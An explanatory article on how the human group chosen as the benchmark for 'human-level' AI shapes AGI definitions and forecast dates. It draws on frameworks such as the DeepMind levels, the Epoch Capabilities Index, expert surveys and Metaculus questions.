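# How the choice of human reference class shifts AGI timeline estimates

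## What "human-level" means in AGI forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across a wide range of mental work, unlike a chess program, which matches them at one task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Forecasts of AGI's arrival now come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction sites, groups that build quantitative models and the heads of AI companies. Most of these forecasts describe AGI by comparing machines with people.

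The question "When will AI reach human level?" can't be answered with a date until the person asking specifies which humans the machine must match, at which tasks, how the match will be judged, and what probability the date stands for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds much the same gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and shows how they affect the verdict. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, against five families of definition and one sceptical position. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, and three other families did not. The economic family gave no verdict without evidence of machines replacing workers, and the sceptical position rejects yes-or-no answers. The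 same systems were judged in every case, but one person did all the scoring, so the tally is an illustration rather than a measurement.

### Four things a date depends on

The group of people an AI must match before it counts as human-level is the *human reference class*. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the first problem Anthony Aguirre identifies with "human level" is that people differ enormously in their ability at any given mental task. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that researchers often worsen this problem by comparing models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers.

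*Breadth* is how many kinds of task the AI must do at the required level: some, most or all, with or without physical ones. It varies independently of skill. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Breadth also changes how demanding a reference class is. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page by AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI experts, notes that a machine at least as good as a human at every skill would be far better than a human at many of them. If the AI must do all tasks, the forecast date depends on when its weakest skill reaches the required level.

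Whether a model counts as human-level also depends on the measure. A forecaster can count exam scores, paid work done, or work done at a competitive price, and these measures can give different results for models of the same generation. Romero and colleagues cite state-of-the-art models that scored 85 to 88 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions where specialists average about 70, alongside tests of AI agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70 percent of human performance. AI Impacts asks whether a system that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, and separates "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost", which machines would need to reach to compete with people for jobs.

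A forecast date also depends on the probability attached to it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of happening within 3 years, 30 percent within 6, 50 percent within 10 and 75 percent within 25. The *median forecast date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened, here ten years from now. This forecaster still sees an even chance that the milestone comes later than that or never, including a 25 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years or never happens. Two forecasters with these same probabilities will seem to disagree if one newspaper reports the first's 10 percent date, three years away, and another reports the second's median, ten years away. Surveys must also combine the different probability curves of their respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) fitted gamma distributions, a family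 of smooth probability curves, to the answers of 1,714 respondents and reported the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 percent.

### Three thresholds

The *average-adult threshold* is performance equal to that of a typical adult without special training in the task. A prominent definition near this threshold, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is an AI that at least equals a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper follows a standard psychological theory in dividing cognition into ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, speed, working memory and long-term memory storage. It adapts its tests from ones psychologists give to people. Each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score, and a score of 100 percent means AGI. The score does not cover physical skills or running costs.

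This standard is higher than the average adult's level. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than having a college degree, and their mathematics domain includes calculus. Other parts of the test set a very low bar that machines still missed. Forming lasting memories takes no education, yet GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, scored zero for long-term memory storage. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 57 percent overall. If a definition requires competence in every domain, a system that beats most people at algebra can therefore still fall short of a threshold set at ordinary people.

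Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, use a baseline closer to the ordinary adult. They compare machines with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. People and machines do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the evaluator calculates the percentage of the sample that the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. A machine above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each faculty.

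The *median-worker threshold* is performance equal to that of the middle-ranked person among those who do the task for a living. The nearest well-known scheme is an earlier one from the same company, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Above a zero level for ordinary software, it has five levels of performance:

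- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than all humans.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is a level 4 narrow system. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most," but they guess it will be very high and less than 100 percent. They think "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier definitions of AGI.

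In this scheme, "skilled" adults are those who have the relevant skill, whether or not they earn a living by it. Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, where the comparison group is all adults who are literate and fluent in English. The median member of that group writes far worse than the median journalist. For brain surgery, the adults who have the skill are roughly the surgeons themselves. "Competent" is therefore near the average-adult threshold for common skills and near the median-worker threshold for rare ones.

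Even "the median professional" needs a definition. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SATs, the American college entrance exams, had trained professionally for the task. The group explains that without this adjustment, the bar would vary with the size and competence of each profession.

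The *top-expert threshold* is performance equal to that of the best people in the field. The AI Futures Project calls its version top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". In its model, the group tests for this by whether the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. Many people in those jobs are not top experts, so the test may be easier to meet than the definition.

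An example calculation shows how far apart these groups can be. Romero and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by the share *p* of the world's population who would succeed at it, with level *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). If the base B is 10, a tenth as many people succeed at each extra level (they later estimate B separately for each ability). In this example, one person in 500 practises a profession, and every practitioner is better at the work than every outsider.

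| Standard to match | Share of people who reach it | Level *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the whole population | 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 99th percentile of the whole population | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |
| Median practitioner | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 99th percentile of practitioners | 1 in 50,000 | 4.7 |

In this invented case, the 99th percentile of the general population is a lower bar than the 50th percentile of practitioners. The two DeepMind frameworks differ in this way, although Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. Burnell and colleagues take percentiles of a broad sample, while Morris and colleagues take percentiles of people with the skill. The two methods should differ much less for basic faculties such as attention, which everyone uses. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. The levels also measure how rare a performance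 is among people, and a rare performance may be easy for a machine.

### Definitions that name no group

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." but doesn't specify which humans. If it means typical adults without training, the bar is low, since such people could not do most skilled jobs at all. An employer would more naturally think of the workers who now hold the jobs, which gives the median-worker threshold. "Outperform humans" can also mean that no human does the work better. Morris and colleagues lean toward this stricter reading and match the charter's definition with their 99th-percentile level.

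The charter also doesn't mention price or specify whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues note that "economically valuable work" might imply robots, but doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company shut its robotics research division in 2021. It is also unclear whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, hours worked or wages earned. OpenAI's later *Our vision for the future of AGI* is even looser, describing AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans".

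Researchers have also left the human comparison group unspecified in surveys. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the main milestone in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than "human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines full automation of labor (FAOL) by the same standard, applied to every occupation. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* depends on a fixed list of tests. The tests are "all completable by at least some humans" in the wording mirrored on the prediction market Manifold, and the Longterm Wiki's copy includes general robotic capabilities.

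Some definitions have a human comparison group that their label doesn't reveal. One Metaculus question about human-machine parity requires a machine to outscore at least two of three people in a two-hour exam. *Taboo human level intelligence*, written by a physics graduate, reports that its author was not at all confident of passing that exam. Other definitions don't refer to people at all. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world GDP among the proposed criteria. METR itself uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that last months.

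### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Human reference class | Breadth | Physical tasks | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | Well-educated, "highly proficient" adult | All of ten cognitive domains | No | None |
| Burnell and colleagues: profile above the median | Median of adults with upper secondary education | All of ten faculties | Motor movements count as one kind of output | None |
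| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | 50th percentile of adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | No | None |
| Morris and colleagues: Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile of adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | No | None |
| METR: AGI | Experts | Vast majority of non-physical work | No | None |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Must do any 10% of the jobs in its test on half of US AI computing power |
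| OpenAI: charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | None |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: HLMI | "Human workers" | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*: FAOL | "Human workers" | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | "At least some humans" | Fixed list of tests | Yes | None |

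Few pairs of rows differ only in reference class. Moving from the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues to TED-AI raises the reference class from educated adults to top experts, but it also changes the evidence from psychological tests to whole jobs and adds a limit on computing power. Competent AGI and HLMI differ in every column. HLMI and FAOL share a reference class and a cost condition, so a gap between their forecast dates must come from something else, such as the step from tasks to occupations or how respondents understood the questions.

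Comparing definitions within a single scheme can isolate the effect of the reference class. Competent and Exceptional AGI differ only in the percentile, so if a forecaster gave median dates 6 and 9 years away for them, the three-year gap would reflect the choice of humans. If one forecaster put Competent AGI 6 years away and another put HLMI 20 years away, the 14-year gap would also reflect differences between the definitions in breadth, robotics and price, as well as the forecasters' different expectations of AI progress. The two dates alone would not show how much each factor contributed.

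## How long AI takes to go from average to expert performance

When two definitions of AGI differ only in the people a machine must match, the gap between their dates depends on how far apart those people are in skill and how fast AI improves. On a scale that measures both people and machines, the relation is a simple division:

crossing time = (higher human level − lower human level) ÷ AI's gain per year

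The *crossing time* is the number of years AI takes to go from one human skill level to a higher one. Dividing the gap between the two levels by AI's initial rate of improvement gives an estimate that assumes the rate stays constant. If AI's improvement speeds up, the crossing takes less time than estimated.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind for AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is from the overlapping results of many AI models, and a good score on a hard benchmark is more informative. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

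In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from then until June 2026, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without such reasoning.

Suppose experts are 42 points above average adults. At 14 points a year, AI would take 3 years to go from average to expert performance. At twice that rate it would take 1.5 years, and at the older rate of 6 points a year it would take 7. The 42-point gap is only an illustration, but it is larger than the gap of about 36 points between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

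The example also shows that the choice of human reference class changes a forecast by fewer years if the forecaster expects fast progress. Progress may be speeding up. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, when the trend line was at about 168. That score is at the top of the line's 90 percent prediction range, so the trend could still be unchanged and the model unusually good.

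### Chess, Go and photographs

AI Impacts has looked up how long machines took to cross the human range in several older tasks.

| Task | Lower human level | Machines reached it | Higher human level | Machines reached it | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | 1957 | Highest human rating | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Before 1987 | Best player in the world | 2017 | Over 30 years |
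| ImageNet photographs | Untrained person | 2012 | Trained person | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the best scale of the three, the Elo rating. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner rates about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200, while the human record is 2882. The start date is poorly supported because it comes from a graph in a 1999 book by Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above every human rating then and the later record too. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that the machine was stronger overall.

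Those dates imply an average gain of about 43 Elo points a year. If the gain had been steady, machines would have taken about 16 years each to go from beginner to average player, from average player to professional, and from professional to the human record. "From average to expert" could therefore mean 16, 32 or 49 years in the same game. The figure depends largely on whether "average" means a typical adult, who has never studied chess and plays like a beginner, or the average person who plays regularly.

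The Go figures are rougher because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses to estimate that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and they may have reached that level much earlier. Grace uses 2017 as the end date. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May of that year, and in October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

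ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test how well people or programs can name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people, the researchers and some friends, without a time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19. The paper's upper benchmark was the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. The neural network AlexNet beat the median of the five in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent, but not the best of them. Another network beat the trained annotator three years later, in 2015, with 4.5 percent.

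Much of the difference between 49 years and 3 probably comes from how skilled the best humans are at each task. The best chess and Go professionals have studied since childhood and are far better than beginners, but nobody makes a career of sorting ImageNet photographs. If thousands of people had, the best might have made far fewer errors than the annotator, and AI would have taken longer to reach their level. AI also improved at different rates. It crossed the ImageNet range in the first years of deep neural networks' success at the task, but began crossing the chess and Go ranges decades earlier, on much weaker computers.

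Recent crossings look more like ImageNet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years, on tasks with clear limits and checkable answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39 percent in late 2023, compared with 65 percent for specialists. About a year later, models had passed the specialists. But these intervals start from AI's level when each test was made, not from the level of an average person. They also cover only completed crossings, which leaves out the slow ones.

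### Putting people on the scale behind the ECI

A more direct measurement places people and current models on the same scale. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* did this with Rosetta Stone, the statistical method behind the ECI, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed. The lab collected human scores on the same benchmarks from published studies and entered each group of people into the database as if it were another AI model. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models over time and worked out when the line crosses each human level.

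| Group | Who is in it | Score | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Online crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | PhD-level specialists and expert professionals | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | Elite performers, such as Fields medallists | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

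By these dates, AI took 29 months to go from average human to domain expert, and it will take another 29 to reach the top performer. Both distances are about two units, so the pace is roughly 0.8 units a year. The pace is even because it comes from a single straight-line fit. Scores from models measured on both scales suggest that one unit equals somewhat less than 20 ECI points, though the conversion is rough because the lab changed the set of benchmarks. The distance from average human to domain expert would then be a little under 40 ECI points, close to the 42 in the example above.

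The lab also scored committees of domain experts at 2.97, using team results or the agreement among several specialists. At the fitted pace, requiring AI to match a committee instead of one specialist adds about half a year.

These dates are based only on technical and scientific tests, and most groups have just two to four scores. The average human's scores include 34.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 88.4 percent on a school-level science test. One of the domain experts' three scores is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The other two, 81.2 and 69.7 percent, come from different groups of specialists who took the same GPQA questions. Because the expert level changes by more than ten percentage points depending on which experts are chosen, the crossing date can't be precise to the month.

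The estimate of the top-performer level rests on even less evidence. It uses the best player's result on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs on a map, and the 90 percent that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored on a set of competition problems. The lab gives a 95 percent interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for AI reaching this level, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about the level itself. If the true level is half a unit higher or lower, the estimated date moves by about seven months, which puts it outside the interval.

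A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post objected that the claims can't be true in any ordinary sense, since both average humans and experts still have jobs. The lab replied that real specialists had taken these tests under time limits and had done worse than the leading models. It agrees that this doesn't mean the models can replace specialists at work, where tasks are ambiguous and take much longer. The dates are therefore best read as the dates when AI overtakes humans on exam questions.

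The comparison also depends on who counts as the "average human". Some of the lab's baselines come from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which is the kind of convenience sample that Romero and colleagues criticise. Their own difficulty levels require an estimate of the share of the world's population who would succeed. To get it, they give a language model questions from public tests such as PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries, along with a description of the test-takers and the share who got each question right. They ask the model to estimate the worldwide share, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. For some tests with subgroup results, they checked whether the method could predict the whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best version made only small errors.

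With this calibration, AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities. The world's population includes many people with little schooling, so the average person would probably do worse than a crowd worker on an academic test. Measured against the world average, AI would therefore pass the average person earlier but the expert on the same date, which makes the crossing time longer. The main weakness of this calibration is that the world figures are a language model's guesses about people who never took the tests.

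### Moving up within a profession

The lab's groups are too coarse to separate a typical professional from a very good one. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay mainly about what happens after AI passes the best humans, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how fast AI moves up the range of skill within a single profession. The estimate uses *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase.

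Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations of the ability found within a profession, while also paying for three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. An alternative version of the guess is a 20-fold improvement in rank, for instance from 2,000th best to 100th. Effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 tenfold steps. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly 1.4 standard deviations a year. Greenblatt's example is a profession of two million people, and for that profession the crossing times from the median worker are as follows:

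| Level to reach | Approximate rank | Years from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the median | 300,000th | 0.7 |
| 2 standard deviations | 50,000th | 1.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2,700th | 2.1 |
| 4 standard deviations | 63rd | 2.8 |
| 5 standard deviations | Just above the best person | 3.5 |

"Expert level" is often used for anything from the second row of the table to the last, and AI would reach those two levels two years apart. Whether "human-level" means the median worker or someone at the 84th percentile (the first row) matters less, because AI would reach the 84th percentile about eight months after the median.

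The evidence for the rate is thin. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Those standard deviations measure the spread among people who take the exams, and the spread among working lawyers or engineers may be larger or smaller. Greenblatt gives the rate "huge error bars" and suspects it is too fast near the top of the human range, based on how long AI has taken to cross that range in the past. The times in the last rows of the table are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

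### How breadth can reverse the order of the thresholds

On any single task, AI can't reach the expert's level before the average person's. Across several tasks, a definition that asks for experts can still come true before one that asks for average adults, if it asks for fewer tasks. The dates in this table are invented to show how:

| Task (invented dates) | Average adult | Median worker | Top expert |
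|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Office projects | 2024 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Manual assembly | 2033 | 2035 | 2038 |

If AGI means matching the average adult at all three tasks, it arrives in 2033, when AI reaches that level at manual assembly, the last of the three. Defining AGI as matching top experts at any two of the tasks moves the date four years earlier, to 2029, even though experts are a more demanding reference class.

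In this table, raising the standard from average adult to top expert on the same tasks adds four or five years, while going from two tasks to all three adds eight or nine. AI therefore reaches expert level on two tasks before it reaches average level on all three. This happens because AI takes only five years to go from average to expert at office projects, but reaches average skill at manual assembly nine years after it reaches average skill at office projects. The same order occurs whenever the slowest task lags behind the others by longer than AI takes to go from average to expert on them.

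The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found a related reversal in its own data. Its main analysis leaves out eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and visual puzzles that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When the lab put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert, partly because crowd workers had mostly taken the easy tests and specialists the hard ones. The lab then filled in perfect scores for the better-educated groups on tests where average people got over 90 percent, and most of the expert groups moved back above the average human. But the average human's position still seems too high, and the single scale can't properly represent a machine that answers PhD-level questions but fails at puzzles most people can do.

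AI's abilities in late 2026 are about as uneven as those in the invented table. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reported that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture was a central open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. In November, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had solved two open problems in black hole physics. The best people in these fields had not solved these problems, so AI has reached at least the top-expert threshold for this kind of work.

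The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid for the work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3 percent, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. Two equally good freelancers, judged without ties, would each win about half the time, so 41.3 percent is a little below the median-worker threshold if the professionals in the comparison are typical. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a stricter trial in which Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee.

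The choice of tasks can change the result greatly, even when AI is compared with the same kind of human. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with experienced professionals, but GDPval uses more self-contained pieces of work, drawn from 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the professionals on just under half of the GDPval tasks. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index that year scored 2.5 percent.

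AI is further behind at physical work. Robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Most adults can do such tasks without training, so AI does not yet meet a definition that requires average-adult performance at everything, including housework, even in a year when it has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not.

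## What surveys, Metaculus and forecasting models show when the threshold changes

To isolate the effect of the human reference class, the same forecaster would have to predict dates for two milestones that differ only in which people AI must match. Published forecasts rarely include such a pair. They do include many pairs of milestones that also differ in other ways, and readers can check what those differences are.

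### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts survey

The widest gap is between two forecasts that use the same human reference class. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025, gives their combined forecast as a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. HLMI means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL applies the same test to every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Because both definitions compare machines with human workers, the reference class cannot explain the 69-year gap.

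Differences between respondents can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. It got 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median respondent gave HLMI a 30 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2 percent chance.

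Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers call the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts surprising and don't know what causes it. They suggest it may be a framing effect and point to two differences between the questions. Only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. And respondents to the FAOL question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, followed by an occupation they expected to be among the last. The paper's preprint adds that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

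The survey's other answers support the framing explanation. Respondents expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers to come after HLMI, although HLMI includes everything those people do. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but 24 years to reach HLMI. People seem to give later dates when they have a particular hard job in mind. The physical-work explanation looks weaker, because respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, as the last to be automated.

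The estimates in this survey depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. Both versions defined HLMI the same way, but the 50 percent point was 17 years away in one and 34 in the other. Adamczewski prefers to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast, with a median of 2073.

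### Survey questions that do change the people

A few of the survey's narrower questions name different groups of people. One is when AI will beat novices at half of all Atari video games after 20 minutes of play. Another is when it will beat professional game testers at all of them, without game-specific knowledge. In the 2016 round, the median answers were 6.6 years for novices and 8.8 for professionals. Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to beat novices first, and expected both within ten years. The 2.2-year gap doesn't reflect skill alone, because the professional question also covers twice as many games, which makes it harder, and drops the 20-minute limit, which makes it easier.

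Elsewhere in the 2016 round, a lower human standard came with a later date. Respondents expected AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds in 3 years and at StarCraft 2 in 6. They expected it to take 12.4 years to match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game after playing for less than ten minutes. Requiring AI to learn any game quickly delayed the forecast by more than lowering the standard from champion to novice brought it forward.

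Survey answers from 2023 provide another pair of estimates, for mathematics. The median was 22 years until AI could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 years until it could solve a long-standing problem that had defeated everyone. The five-year gap is a rough measure of how much longer respondents expected AI to take to go from matching a very good professional to surpassing the best. Both estimates now look too long, because AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing open problem, three years after the survey.

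An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), comes closer to a clean test. It defined HLMI as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". About 550 people in four groups were asked in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2040.

One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The doubt is reasonable, because a typical adult can't do surgery or write software. Read literally, the wording sets the average-adult threshold, which is almost no threshold in professions where the average adult has no skill. Most respondents probably pictured a typical member of each profession, which would make it the median-worker threshold. Müller and Bostrom also regretted not specifying whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most people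 work in.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey, three years later, used the stricter definition of HLMI, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its median was 2061. That is 21 years later than the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but differences in sampling alone could account for perhaps half of the gap. The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, had a median of 2040, while the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors had a median of 2050. The broader range of tasks, the cost condition and any other change in the respondents would have to account for the rest.

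In the survey's more useful follow-up question, respondents estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would soon follow. This question still covers most professions but changes the comparison from a typical human to every human. The median answers were 10 percent within 2 years and 75 percent within 30, and a straight line between those points reaches 50 percent at about 19 years. For the most-cited authors, the median reaches 50 percent at 30 years. Some of that time is due to the word "greatly", which requires more than beating the best person.

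Müller and Bostrom also report a 2009 survey by Baum and colleagues of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Respondents gave 2030 for AI that passes a third-grade exam, meant for nine-year-olds, and 2045 for AI that does research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The second estimate is 15 years later, but the two thresholds differ in the task as well as in the people AI is compared with.

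No large survey has repeated the AI Impacts questions since 2023. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large-scale expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer panel that has been running since the summer of 2025. This panel has also been asked about AGI, but it includes superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the general public.

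A smaller survey shows how much estimates depend on who answers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Forecasters who had taken part in the project's survey on 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts date. Some of the gap must come from the definition, which leaves out physical work and the cost condition. Some must also come from the survey's later date and its respondents, whose timelines the project calls "fairly aggressive". Both definitions require machines to outperform humans, so the reference class probably explains little of the gap.

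### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus publishes community forecasts for two kinds of general AI. On 26 October 2026, the median for the first "weakly general" system was 3 September 2027, with a displayed range of 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the first "general" system it was 8 November 2030, with a range of 26 March 2028 to October 2036. Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. To count, a single system must meet every criterion on the relevant list:

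| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A typical college-educated human could easily do all of it | At least some humans could do all of it |
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam and 90% on average |
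| Other skills | Explore all the rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after under 100 hours of play | 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The reference class rises between the lists. An average of 90 percent on MMLU is far above what non-specialists score in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data. But AI has already overtaken specialists on comparable exams, so this criterion is unlikely to delay the date. The longer Turing test still requires the machine to pass for a person, not an expert, and is harder mainly because the judges have more time and more kinds of evidence.

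The remaining requirement is the model car, which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that robotics lags behind other abilities, so the general-AI definition could be harder to satisfy than one about remote work or scientific research. The same article describes the definition as too easy in another respect, because it omits long projects and new scientific insight. Much of the gap of three years and two months may therefore come from breadth, and the share due to the reference class could be close to zero.

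Another Metaculus forecast supports this reading. Its 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after the first weakly general one. Adding that to September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Superintelligence normally means AI well beyond the best humans, so the forecasts put a much higher human threshold earlier than a lower one that also requires a robot. Adding medians from different groups of forecasters is crude, and the range around the 28.1 months runs from 8 to 117, but this order would be unlikely if the dates depended mainly on the level of human skill.

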